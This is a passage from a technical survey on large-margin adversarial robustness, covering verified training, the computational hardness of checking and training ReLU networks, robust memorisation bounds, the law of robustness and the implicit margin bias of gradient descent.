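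After each round of training, a verifier based on integer programming either proves that the property holds or returns a counterexample, such as a page that scores lower with three threads than with one. The method turns the counterexample into a constraint on the numbers that the rules add, retrains the classifier under all the constraints so far and calls the verifier again. Each constraint covers every pair of inputs that triggers the same rules as the counterexample, so it removes infinitely many violations. The method reports failure if the constraints become contradictory, but any classifier it returns has the property for all inputs.

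Chen and colleagues enforced five properties together on a classifier for Twitter spam accounts. It detected 81.6% of spam accounts, compared with 87.0% for an ordinary boosted ensemble, and its false alarm rate was 2.4%, compared with 2.3%. The median training time on this dataset was 29 hours, compared with about a minute for the ordinary ensemble.

None of these five properties is the large-margin requirement. The closest one keeps the score from changing by more than 5 when every feature moves by at most a tenth of its standard deviation. An account with a score above 5 therefore keeps its label under such a change, but nothing forces the training points to have scores that far from zero.

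*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) applies a similar procedure to the margin itself. Its classifiers predict the sign of a polynomial g in the input coordinates. For a fixed input, the value of g is linear in its coefficients, even if g is curved as a function of x. Every constraint yᵢ g(xᵢ + δ) > 0 is therefore a linear inequality on the coefficients, and the infinitely many constraints together describe a convex set. The ellipsoid algorithm, a standard method for convex problems, can search this set without listing the constraints. It only needs a subroutine that finds a violated constraint whenever the current coefficients violate one, which means finding the worst point in a ball around a training input.

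For quadratic polynomials, the difficulty of that subroutine depends on the norm. In L∞, a term such as x₁x₂ makes the best way to perturb one coordinate depend on how the other is perturbed, and finding the worst point is NP-hard. Awasthi and colleagues use an approximate method that either finds an adversarial example within a constant times ε√(log d) or proves that there is none within ε. If some quadratic classifier has margin ε, their training procedure finds one whose guaranteed margin is smaller by a factor of order √(log d). They also prove that, under a standard complexity assumption, no polynomial-time method can avoid losing some margin.

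In L2, rotating the coordinates removes the mixed terms and leaves the ball unchanged. A search over a single number then finds the worst point. The theorem of Awasthi and colleagues also covers other Lp norms, including L2, so the ellipsoid algorithm can enforce a fixed L2 margin on quadratic classifiers with no loss beyond numerical precision.

A linear boundary is therefore sufficient for exact enforcement but not necessary. Exact enforcement depends mostly on whether one can compute the worst point in each ball. Even when this is possible, training can be hard, because the parameters of many models do not enter the score linearly. For example, the worst point for a single decision tree is easy to find, but Andriushchenko and Hein note that fitting an optimal tree is NP-complete, so they build theirs one split at a time. For ReLU networks, even finding the worst point is NP-hard.

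## How hard the requirement is for neural networks in the worst case

A ReLU network alternates linear maps with the function max(0, z). With one hidden layer of h neurons, its score is

g(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₕ max(0, wₕ·x + bₕ) + c.

Moving x by δ changes the quantity inside each maximum by wⱼ·δ, as in a linear classifier. But this change affects the score only while the quantity is positive, so its effect depends on x as well as δ, and there is no known counterpart to the dual-norm formula for the lowest score in a ball.

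The score is still linear between the hyperplanes wⱼ·x + bⱼ = 0, where the neurons switch on or off. Within each of these linear pieces, a linear programme can find the lowest score in an L∞ ball. Solving one programme for every piece that meets the ball would therefore check the margin exactly, but there can be far too many pieces. A hidden layer of 100 neurons divides a two-dimensional input space into at most 5,051 pieces. With 3,072 inputs, the limit is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Adding layers can also multiply the pieces. A layer of two neurons can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half, and 30 such layers in a row give over a billion pieces on a single input coordinate.

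A large number of linear pieces does not by itself make the problem hard. The function |x₁| + … + |x_d| takes 2d neurons and has 2ᵈ pieces, but its minimum over an L∞ ball is easy to find by minimizing over each coordinate separately. A hardness proof therefore has to rule out all such efficient methods.

Training has a further problem, because the acceptable weights do not form a convex set. Take a single input coordinate, + points at −2 and 2, a − point at 0, and the network

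g(x) = max(0, ux) + max(0, vx) − 1.

With u = 1 and v = −1, the score is |x| − 1, which has a margin of 1. Swapping the two weights gives the same function. Halfway between these two settings, u and v are both 0, the score is −1 everywhere, and the network misclassifies both + points. Reordering the neurons of any hidden layer also produces equivalent settings. A local optimum is therefore no longer guaranteed to be the global one.

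### Checking one point

A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. If the question is whether a ball contains an input with a different label, the obvious proof of a "yes" is such an input.

This proof is short only if inputs have limited precision, because an arbitrary real number may have infinitely many digits. For real-valued inputs, the proof can instead list the neurons that are switched on. This list identifies a linear piece, which a linear programme can then search. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, points out that such arguments are special cases of a 1985 theorem by Eduardo Sontag on formulas built from linear inequalities.

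Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, extended this result to the question of whether an adversarial example exists. Like the hardness proof for tree ensembles, both proofs start from 3-SAT, and they encode its Boolean formulas as networks.

A network that Wurm uses for other proofs gives a compact version of the argument. Each variable has one input coordinate z between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The literal "a" has the value max(0, 2z − 1), and "not a" has the value max(0, 1 − 2z). A clause's value is the sum of its literals' values, capped at 1. A few ReLU neurons compute each of these values, and the network's output M(z) is the sum of the values of all m clauses.

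If every coordinate is 0 or 1, M counts the satisfied clauses. We can round each coordinate of any other input z to 0 or 1, with 1/2 going to 0. If a clause is false after rounding, all its literals had value 0 before rounding, so it contributed nothing to M(z). M(z) is therefore at most the number of clauses that the rounded input satisfies. At the centre of the cube, where every coordinate is 1/2, M is 0.

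To turn this into a margin check, let the score be

g(z) = m − 1/2 − M(z),

and put a training point labelled +1 at the centre. Its L∞ ball of radius 1/2 is the whole cube. If some assignment satisfies all m clauses, the score at the matching corner is −1/2, which violates the margin. If no assignment does, M never exceeds m − 1 and the score is at least 1/2 throughout the ball. The point therefore has the required margin exactly when the formula has no solution. For example, the clauses "a or b" and "not a or b" both hold when b is true, so the ball contains a violation. Adding the clause "not b" makes the formula unsatisfiable and the ball safe.

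Marro and Lombardi replace the gradual slopes with steep step functions. Any move away from 1/2 that the input precision allows then sets a variable, so their theorem also covers L2 and the other Lp norms.

The opposite question, whether a ball contains no label change, is coNP-complete. A single adversarial example proves that a margin fails, however large the network. Nobody knows how to give a comparably short proof of the margin for every network that has it, and most complexity theorists believe this is impossible. The hardness depends on the ReLU function. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that if every neuron just outputs its weighted sum, the corresponding question becomes a linear programme.

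### Finding weights that give a margin

Training requires finding weights that keep the label the same for every input in the ball. Deciding whether such weights exist is like deciding whether a chess player has a move that wins against every reply.

The class Σ₂ᵖ contains problems of this form if the weights and inputs have short descriptions and the final condition is quick to check. It includes both NP and coNP, and most complexity theorists believe it is strictly larger than either. If so, even a computer that could solve any NP problem in a single step would not solve every Σ₂ᵖ problem in polynomial time.

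Marro and Lombardi prove that finding weights that make a ReLU network robust at a single point is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Their proof starts from the problem of deciding, for a formula with two groups of variables, u and v, whether some setting of u makes the formula false for every setting of v. They build a network in which the input coordinates encode v, as in the checking proof, and weights that are 0 or 1 encode u. The network always assigns class 0 to the centre of the ball, and elsewhere it assigns class 1 exactly when the formula is true. Weights that keep the label constant over the ball therefore exist exactly when some setting of u makes the formula false for every setting of v.

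The theorem assumes that inputs have a fixed size and precision, as digital images do. Each ball then contains only finitely many inputs, so the difficulty cannot come from uncountably many constraints.

The theorem also lets the problem specify which weights count as valid. Otherwise the task would be trivial, because setting the last layer's weights to zero gives a constant classifier, and that is robust everywhere. In the proof, only weights of 0 and 1 are valid. (The theorem's printed formula would accept any invalid weights as a solution, but the proof requires weights that are both valid and robust.)

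This condition limits how far the theorem applies to ordinary training. A training set with two labels rules out constant classifiers without any list of valid weights, but the theorem does not cover that case. The theorem also does not show that the task is hard for a large network with freely adjustable weights, which may have many solutions, some of them easy to find.

With real-valued weights, the problem no longer fits naturally into this framework. A ReLU network with fixed weights obeys linear constraints on each piece, but when the weights are unknown, each layer multiplies them by unknown outputs from the layer before, so the constraints become polynomial. The natural class for such problems is ∃ℝ, which contains the problems that can be reduced in polynomial time to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Wurm notes that training a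 ReLU network is ∃ℝ-complete even without a margin requirement. Repairing a network, a related task, means changing its weights so that it meets a specification for all inputs. Wurm places this task one level higher, in the real-number counterpart of Σ₂ᵖ.

Some of the difficulty of large-margin training is therefore the difficulty of training networks even without a margin. Quadratic classifiers isolate the difficulty that the margin adds. Awasthi and colleagues point out that when some quadratic classifier labels the data perfectly, polynomial-time methods can find one that does. Enforcing a full L∞ margin on quadratic classifiers is therefore hard only because they must label the entire L∞ ball around each training point correctly.

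### Few inputs do not make checking easy

The formula proofs use one input coordinate for each variable, so their hard networks have many inputs. Real data may effectively have far fewer dimensions than coordinates. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) studies whether checking is easier when d is small.

One exact algorithm lists the network's linear pieces layer by layer and solves a linear programme on each. For a network with d inputs and k hidden layers of h neurons, its running time is about h^(kd), times a polynomial in the size of the network's description. This is polynomial for any fixed d and k, but the exponent grows with d. A better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent of h, with a running time such as 2ᵈ·h. A problem that has such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable with respect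 to d. With ten inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, 2ᵈ·h is about a million, while hᵈ is 10³⁰.

Froese and colleagues show that such a method is unlikely to exist. Even with one hidden layer, deciding whether the score is positive anywhere is W[1]-hard in the input dimension d, which is strong evidence that the problem is not fixed-parameter tractable. Each further hidden layer moves the problem at least one step up a hierarchy of classes believed to be increasingly hard. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that no method solves 3-SAT on n variables in time subexponential in n, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to d. Listing all the pieces is therefore close to optimal in the worst case. The lower bounds on running time also apply to general network verification.

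The proof starts from the problem of choosing one node of each colour in a graph with d colours, so that every two chosen nodes are connected. The network has one input per colour, and each node corresponds to a number that its colour's input can take. No two pairs of these numbers have the same sum, so the sum of two inputs identifies the pair of nodes. The highest possible score is d + d(d − 1)/2 if such a choice exists, and at least 1 lower if not. This proof needs only d inputs, whereas an ordinary NP-hardness proof can use any number.

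The problem is hard even for networks with a single input, if they have enough layers. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that deciding whether some input value between 0 and 1 produces an output that meets a given condition is NP-complete for ReLU networks with only four neurons per layer. The interval from 0 to 1 is the ball of radius 1/2 around 1/2 in every norm, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of norm.

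The proof stores an assignment of n variables in the digits of one number. In base 4, a digit 1 stands for true and a digit 3 for false. The gap between these digits lets a continuous function tell them apart, which it could not do with binary digits. A small repeated block of neurons then outputs zero only very close to the 2ⁿ valid numbers, and the later layers test the clauses one at a time. With one neuron per layer, the problem is solvable in polynomial time. Its complexity for widths of two and three remains open.

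### Lipschitz constants

The output margin bounds the input margin only when combined with the score's Lipschitz constant L. For a linear classifier, L is the dual norm of the weight vector, ‖w‖∗. A ReLU network has a weight vector for each linear piece, and L is the largest dual norm of these vectors, so finding it exactly again means searching the pieces.

Froese and colleagues show that computing L exactly is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, in every Lp norm, including L1, L2 and L∞. With two hidden layers, even approximating L to within any fixed factor is NP-hard. An upper bound on L can still be quick to compute, and it gives a valid but weaker guarantee on the margin. Some training methods rely on such bounds.

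### Input-convex networks

An input-convex network allows only nonnegative weights after the first layer, which makes its score a convex function of the input. For a training point labelled +1, the worst input in the ball around it is the one with the lowest score. A polynomial-time method can find this input, because minimising a convex function over a ball is a convex problem.

For a point labelled −1, the worst input is the one with the highest score, and the difficulty of finding it depends on the norm. If the network is input-convex, its score reaches its maximum over an L1 or L∞ ball at one of the corners. An L1 ball in d dimensions has only 2d corners, so one can test them all. An L∞ ball has 2ᵈ, which is manageable when d is small, but the general problem is NP-hard. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows why with an input-convex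 network whose inputs correspond to the nodes of a graph. Its score is the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges, which takes two neurons per edge. If each input can range from 0 to 1, the highest score is the largest number of edges that can run between two groups when the nodes are split in two. Finding this number is the Max-Cut problem, which is NP-hard.

In *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) prove that deciding whether a network's L2 Lipschitz constant is at least t is NP-complete, and W[1]-hard with respect to the input dimension, for input-convex networks with one hidden layer, no constant terms and output weights of 1. The L2 Lipschitz constant of such a network equals its highest score in the L2 ball of radius 1 around the origin. The problem is therefore equivalent to deciding whether some input in that ball still has a nonnegative score after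 t is subtracted.

In *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) extend the W[1]-hardness to every Lp norm with rational p strictly between 1 and infinity. However, computing the L1 Lipschitz constant takes polynomial time, and computing the L∞ constant is fixed-parameter tractable. Das and colleagues also list several independent proofs for the L2 case, including one from an automated AI pipeline.

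Approximation is easier. For any fixed relative error, there are methods for approximating the L2 constant in which d affects only a separate factor of the running time. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that, under a standard assumption, no method can both keep this separation and have a running time that grows only polynomially as the error shrinks.

### From worst-case networks to trained ones

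All these results concern methods that must work for every network of a given type. They do not show that any particular network is hard to check, and Marro and Lombardi say they choose their networks without considering how likely such networks are to arise in practice. Results about typical networks would require assumptions about the data and the training algorithm, and such proofs exist only in very specific cases.

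One possible objection is that the constructed networks are fragile. Their weights fit together precisely, so a little random noise might destroy the structure that makes them hard. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programmes can be very slow on specially built problems but is fast on average once random noise perturbs their numbers.

Soltanalian argues that noise does not help in this case. He adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, to every weight and constant of a network with one hidden layer, where the original values lie between −1 and 1. He claims to prove that no exact checker can run in polynomial expected time on the noisy versions of every such network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time.

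The argument uses formulas in which either some assignment satisfies all m clauses or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. In both cases the network's highest score is at least m/60 away from the threshold. The noise's total effect is also proportional to m, but at this noise level it is usually smaller than m/60, and it changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8).

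The result deserves more caution than the longer-established ones because it comes from an unreviewed technical report. Its author, Soltanalian, acknowledges substantial use of language models to explore and audit the proof, design the experiments and draft the text, which is another reason for caution. Even if the result is correct, the original networks are still worst-case constructions, and Soltanalian says the theorem does not predict how long it takes to check trained networks.

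Marro and Lombardi suggest that researchers keep breaking new defences against adversarial examples partly because an attacker has to solve an NP problem, while a defender who trains the network has to solve a Σ₂ᵖ problem. They note that formulas of the "exists, for all" kind are much harder to solve in practice than ordinary satisfiability problems. Their explanation is plausible, but the record of broken defences is weak evidence for it. A defence can also fail because its designers tested it only against weak attacks, which would happen even if robust weights were easy to find. Marro and Lombardi also list other advantages for the attacker, such as being able to concentrate on one input at a time.

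The Σ₂ᵖ result applies only to robustness built in during training. A system can also run an exact search around each input when it arrives, and flag the input if it finds a point within ε that the network labels differently. This requires one NP-hard check per input. It makes undetected attacks within ε impossible, but it doesn't move the decision boundary, so a system whose network has a small margin would flag many legitimate inputs.

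Practical checkers show the same tradeoff between exactness and speed. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that checkers that always reach an answer need exponential time in the worst case, while those based on polynomial-time approximations may fail to prove a property that holds. But the worst case need not occur. Marro and Lombardi computed exact distances to the boundary for most of their test images, on networks with up to about 80,000 parameters.

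The difficulty of checking the requirement on a ball depends largely on how many neurons can switch on or off inside it. A neuron that stays on or stays off throughout the ball acts as a linear function there. If only ten neurons can switch, checking an L∞ ball takes at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 linear programmes, however many neurons the network has. Training can aim to keep more neurons from switching, and some of the networks that Marro and Lombardi measured were trained with a method designed to do this.

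## Whether networks with the margin exist and whether gradient training finds them

No classifier's margin can exceed r, half the smallest distance between training points with different labels. Whether a network with the required margin can exist therefore depends first on whether the ε that researchers usually demand exceeds r.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the distances in L∞ for four image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine broad classes). Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

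| Training set | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes | Cap r | ε as a share of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 29% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 66% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 6% |

The usual ε is below the cap in all four cases, but Yang and colleagues calculated two of the caps after removing duplicate images with conflicting labels and a few very noisy images. SVHN contains one image twice, labelled once as 1 and once as 5, and Restricted ImageNet has three images that appear both as a cat and as a dog. Such a duplicate makes the cap zero, so no classifier meets the requirement for any ε on the complete SVHN or Restricted ImageNet training set.

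Outside image collections, such conflicts can be much more common. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 datasets and found examples with nearly identical features but different labels in five of them, mostly ones with binary features. In the worst case, raising the cap to even 0.00001 would require deleting 32% of the examples.

When the classes are separated, the nearest-neighbour rule has a margin of r. On a finite training set, it predicts the sign of a score that Yang and colleagues use:

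g(x) = (distance from x to the nearest − point − distance from x to the nearest + point) / 2r.

In L∞, a ReLU network can compute this score exactly, because |a| = max(0, a) + max(0, −a) and the larger of a and b is a + max(0, b − a). But the direct construction uses two neurons for every pixel value of every training image, which comes to 307 million neurons in the first layer alone for CIFAR-10.

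Yang and colleagues also trained networks with standard architectures on data that included the test images. A gradient-based search for adversarial examples found none for 99.98% of the images in MNIST, 99.90% in SVHN and 99.99% in CIFAR-10, at the values of ε in the table. These results suggest that networks of ordinary size can come close to the required margin on thousands of real images. They do not prove it, because a search can miss adversarial examples.

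### Robust memorisation

A network memorises n given points when it assigns each one the right label. Robust memorisation also requires the right label throughout a ball around each point, which is the large-margin requirement. The theorems concern how large a network must be to robustly memorise every dataset of a given size.

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, state the answer in terms of the ratio ρ = ε/r, which lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't change when all the inputs are rescaled. They require the network's output to equal the label throughout each ball, not just to have the right sign. This makes little difference, because multiplying a score with the right sign by a large number and clipping it gives the label.

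Without a margin, about √n parameters are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors and the weights that connect the input. The number can be smaller than n because a single weight can store information about many labels in its digits. For an L2 margin, Kim and colleagues show that the following numbers suffice, again up to such factors:

- √n parameters, for ρ up to 1/(5n√d)
- n·d^(1/4)·√ρ parameters, for ρ between 1/(5n√d) and 1/(5√d), if a tiny share of each ball may have the wrong label
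- n·d²·ρ⁴ parameters, for larger ρ.

A margin thus requires almost no extra parameters if it is small enough, but it has to be very small. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, the first range ends at ρ = 0.00000007 and the second at 0.0036. The ratios in the table are all far larger, although they are in L∞ rather than L2. At ρ = 0.5, the third formula gives about 30 billion parameters, while √n is only 224.

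The construction begins by projecting the data onto m dimensions. A suitable projection shrinks the distances between classes by a factor of about √(m/d) at worst but doesn't shrink the radius of the balls. The projected balls stay apart only if ρ is below a constant times √(m/d), so m must grow in proportion to ρ²d. For small ρ, a few dimensions are enough. The network then divides the projected space into a grid, gives each cell a number and memorises which numbers belong to which label.

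The tiny error in the middle range comes from the grid. The cell number jumps at the edge of a cell, but a ReLU network is continuous and can only approximate the jump with a steep slope. For very small ρ, one can shift the grid so that every ball fits inside a single cell. Larger balls cross the edges, and inputs in thin strips along those edges may receive the wrong label. Kim and colleagues can make the strips as thin as they like, but the large-margin requirement does not allow any violations. The best construction they cite for a margin without exceptions in this range needs about n parameters.

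### When a network is too narrow

The first hidden layer needs enough neurons to distinguish the balls. Kim and colleagues prove that for an L∞ margin with ρ above 1/2, some datasets require at least d or n − 1 neurons in that layer, whichever is smaller.

A dataset with d + 1 points shows why. It has a − point at the origin and d + points at e₁, …, e_d, where eⱼ has a 1 in coordinate j and zeros elsewhere. The L∞ distance between the classes is 1, so the cap is 1/2. If the first layer has fewer than d neurons, some nonzero change v to the input has no effect on any of them. We can scale v so that its largest coordinate in absolute value is coordinate j, with the value 1/2. The inputs (eⱼ − v)/2 and (eⱼ + v)/2 differ by v, so the network gives them the same score. But the first is within 1/4 of the origin and the second within 1/4 of eⱼ, which have opposite labels. So no such network, however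 many layers follow the first, can have a margin above 1/4, which is half the cap.

This describes the worst dataset, so SVHN may need fewer neurons even though its ratio is 0.66. The condition is also easy to satisfy in practice, since a convolutional layer that applies 16 filters at every position of a 32-by-32 image already has 16,384 neurons.

For an L2 margin, the first layer needs at least ρ² times the smaller of n − 1 and d neurons. At ρ = 0.5 and the size of CIFAR-10, that is 768 neurons and about 2.4 million weights, far below the 30 billion parameters of the construction. Nobody knows where the true requirement lies between these two parameter counts. Counting how many different labellings a network must be able to produce gives a second lower bound on the number of parameters, of order √(n/(1 − ρ²)) and levelling off at √(nd). Near ρ = 1, this bound exceeds the first only when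 n is larger than about d³.

Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025) show in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* that a width of d + 6 is enough for any L2 margin below the cap, where width is the number of neurons in the largest hidden layer. Their network handles the training points one after another. For each point, a group of layers adds the point's label to a running total if the input is inside that point's ball, and adds nothing if the input is clearly outside. Each layer needs about d neurons just to carry the input to the next group. The depth grows in proportion to nd, up to a logarithmic factor, which for CIFAR-10 means more than a hundred million layers.

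Narrower networks must compress the input in the first layer. With a width k between 7 and d + 5, the construction works as long as

ρ ≤ n^(−2/(k − 6)) / (6.6√d).

If k grows in proportion to the logarithm of n, the power of n stays constant, which explains the paper's title. But the factor √d remains. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, a width of 28 allows only ρ = 0.001. For a fixed ρ such as 0.3, the lower bound of Kim and colleagues requires the width to grow with d if there are enough training points.

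Egosi and colleagues also prove that for any width k below d, there is a dataset that no network of that width, at any depth, can fit robustly if ρ is above 4,832·n^(−2/k). The width must therefore grow with the logarithm of n, but the constant is so large that for 50,000 points the theorem rules out only widths of 1 and 2.

These constructions limit the reach of the Σ₂ᵖ-completeness result for training, which assumes a given architecture and a given set of valid weights. If the network can be arbitrarily large, one can write down its weights point by point, without a search. Like the nearest-neighbour rule, however, the resulting network is only a lookup table. Egosi and colleagues leave open whether networks produced by standard training can memorise robustly at such widths.

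### Why smooth fitting needs more parameters

A well-known theorem seems to require much larger networks. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting n noisy d-dimensional data points smoothly takes on the order of nd parameters. Here a smooth fit is one whose Lipschitz constant L stays bounded as n and d grow, with inputs scaled to a length of about 1. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million.

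*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) restates the theorem's three assumptions. First, the labels contain some noise that cannot be predicted from the inputs. Second, the model depends on p parameters of limited size, and small changes to them change its outputs only slightly. Third, the inputs satisfy isoperimetry or come from a mixture of distributions that do. Isoperimetry means that any function with Lipschitz constant L is close to its average on almost all inputs. The probability that it deviates by t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c.

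The nd comes from estimating the chance that a single function with Lipschitz constant L fits n random labels, each 0 or 1. The function would have to equal 0 on about half of the inputs and 1 on the rest. By isoperimetry, it takes at least one of these values with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance of fitting all n labels is then at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ substantially different functions. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least of order √(nd/p). With only n parameters, L must be at least of order √d.

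This does not contradict the small networks of Kim and colleagues, because the law bounds a Lipschitz constant, while robust memorisation only requires the label to stay constant inside the balls. For example, suppose the inputs are one-dimensional, with a + point at 3 and a − point at −3, and the score is 100x, clipped to lie between −1 and 1. The Lipschitz constant L is 100, but the boundary is at 0 and the margin is 3, the largest possible. With an output margin of m = 1, the guarantee m/L is only 0.01. Small networks for robust memorisation can compute functions with the same shape, flat inside the balls and very steep between them.

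A small Lipschitz constant L does guarantee a margin, and the distance-based score of Yang and colleagues has a small L of 1/r. Its adjustable numbers are the nd coordinates of the training points, which is the order of magnitude that Bubeck and Sellke require. Their law therefore applies to training methods that secure the margin by limiting L over the whole input space, and not to the margin itself.

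Later work extends the law. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers further input distributions, models with several outputs and dependent data points. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) covers two-layer networks with no limit on the size of their weights.

### The margin that gradient descent maximizes

Ordinary training uses gradient descent to reduce a loss at the training points, and this loss has no explicit margin term. Many settings of a large network's weights usually bring the loss close to zero. The training method's tendency to reach some of these settings rather than others is called its implicit bias.

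For linear classifiers, this bias favours a large margin. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that on separable data, gradient descent on the logistic or exponential loss converges in direction to the L2 maximum-margin separator. For a score w·x, the exponential loss is the sum of exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ). No finite w brings this loss to zero, so w keeps growing. As it grows, the points with the lowest yᵢ w·xᵢ dominate the loss and its gradient, until only these points, the support vectors, influence the direction of w.

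Convergence is slow, since the error shrinks like 1 over the logarithm of the number of steps. The result also applies only to L2. If the classifier has a constant b, gradient descent treats it as one more weight, so the limit is the separator that minimizes ‖w‖² + b² rather than ‖w‖² alone.

Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li (2020) proved a counterpart for homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by a positive number α multiplies its output by a fixed power of α. Two-layer ReLU networks without a constant in the output layer have this property, with a power of 2. The theorem concerns gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the exponential or logistic loss. Once the loss is low enough for every training point to have the right label, the direction of the parameter vector θ tends to a stationary point of the problem

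minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ g_θ(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum but need not be even a local one.

When the score is linear and θ = w, this is the hard-margin support vector machine, where a smaller norm means a larger distance to the boundary. But for a network, ‖θ‖ is the total size of the weights in all layers, which does not determine how quickly the score falls near a training point. The problem therefore constrains the output margin only at the n training points, not in the balls around them.

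### Convergence to non-robust networks

Many kinds of ReLU networks have small adversarial perturbations when their weights are random, as they are at the start of training. Training changes the weights, so we cannot infer from this alone what happens afterward. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir use the theorem of Lyu and Li to study the end of training. They describe datasets on which gradient flow produces a two-layer ReLU network with a small L2 margin, although other two-layer networks have a large one.

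The theorem assumes that all n training points have length √d, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1, and that each class makes up at least a fixed share of the points. It also assumes that the points are nearly orthogonal, in the sense that n is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute value of xᵢ·xⱼ for two different points. Then every stationary point of the problem above is a network in which a perturbation of length of order √(d/n) flips the label of every training point. This holds for any width and any initial weights from which the loss goes to zero.

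A robust network can be built by giving each training point its own neuron, active near that point and inactive near the others. If |xᵢ·xⱼ| is at most d/2, for instance, this network has a margin of at least √d/8. Much smaller perturbations are enough to change the trained network's classification. When n is of order d and p stays bounded, the length of these perturbations stays bounded as d grows. When the points are random, n can only be of order √d/log d, and the perturbations have length of order d^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

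Vardi and colleagues illustrate the difference with d exactly orthogonal points. The point xᵢ has √d in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere, and half of the points belong to each class. Consider two networks with one neuron per training point:

- A(x) = the sum of yⱼ max(0, 2xⱼ·x/d − 1) over all j,
- B(x) = the sum of yⱼ max(0, xⱼ·x/d) over all j.

Networks A and B both give every training point an output margin of exactly 1. B has smaller weights and no constants, so the sum of its squared parameters is d + 1, compared with 2d + 4 for A. B therefore ranks above A in the margin problem.

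In A, each training point switches on only its own neuron, and no perturbation shorter than √d/2 can switch on another or bring the score to zero. In B, each training point lies exactly at the threshold of all the other neurons. With d = 3,072, adding 0.036 to each of the 1,536 coordinates that belong to the − points switches on 1,536 neurons with negative output. Each contributes little, but together they cancel the score of a + point. This perturbation has an L2 length of 1.4, whereas A has a margin of 27.7 and the cap is 39.2. The example shows only that a better output margin can come with a worse input margin. The theorem does not apply to it, because for orthogonal data the theorem covers at most (d + 1)/3 points.

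The proof uses the fact that, at a stationary point, every neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of training points. For neurons that raise the score, the + points have positive coefficients and the − points have negative ones, and for neurons that lower the score, the signs are reversed. Moving a + point against the vector z = y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ therefore reduces the input to every neuron that raises the score and increases the input to every neuron that lowers it. Because the points are nearly orthogonal, the inner products between different points are too small to reverse this effect. Some neurons that lower the score may be switched off at first, so the first part of the move brings them to their threshold and the rest pushes the score below zero.

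The direction −z works for every + point, and z works for every − point. Because z depends only on the training set, it also works for every other two-layer network that gradient flow could reach on that set. Vardi and colleagues connect this with the familiar observations that a single perturbation can often change the labels a trained network gives to many images, and that an adversarial example for one network often works on another.

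The theorem's main weakness is its limit on the number of points. For d = 3,072, it covers at most 1,024 orthogonal points and typically fewer than ten random ones, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images that are far from orthogonal. An extension requires only the points with the smallest output margin to be nearly orthogonal, but it guarantees small perturbations for those points alone.

In experiments, the effect persisted well beyond the limit. Vardi and colleagues trained two-layer networks on random points with random labels, with d between 100 and 1,000 and up to d^1.5 points (about 31,600 for the largest d). At least 92% of the points had an output margin within 10% of the smallest one. A single perturbation with length far below √d, subtracted from + points and added to − points, changed the network's classification of all these points. Widths from 100 to 8,000 made little difference. But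 the data had no structure to learn, and training continued until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, much longer than usual, so the experiments are weak evidence about networks trained on photographs. Vardi and colleagues leave open the question of deeper networks. Their theorem covers only training on the original points. Changing the objective, for example by adding an estimate of each point's distance to the boundary, can lead to a different network.

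## Training experiments with estimated distances

The distance from a training point to a network's decision boundary is hard to compute, but a formula can estimate it. Training can then penalize every point whose estimated distance is less than ε. The best-known formula treats the network as linear around each training point.

### The linearised distance

The gradient of g at x, written ∇g(x), lists how quickly the score changes with each input coordinate. For a small change δ,

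g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ.

The right-hand side is linear in δ, so by the dual-norm reduction, the smallest change that brings it to zero has size

|g(x)| / ‖∇g(x)‖∗.

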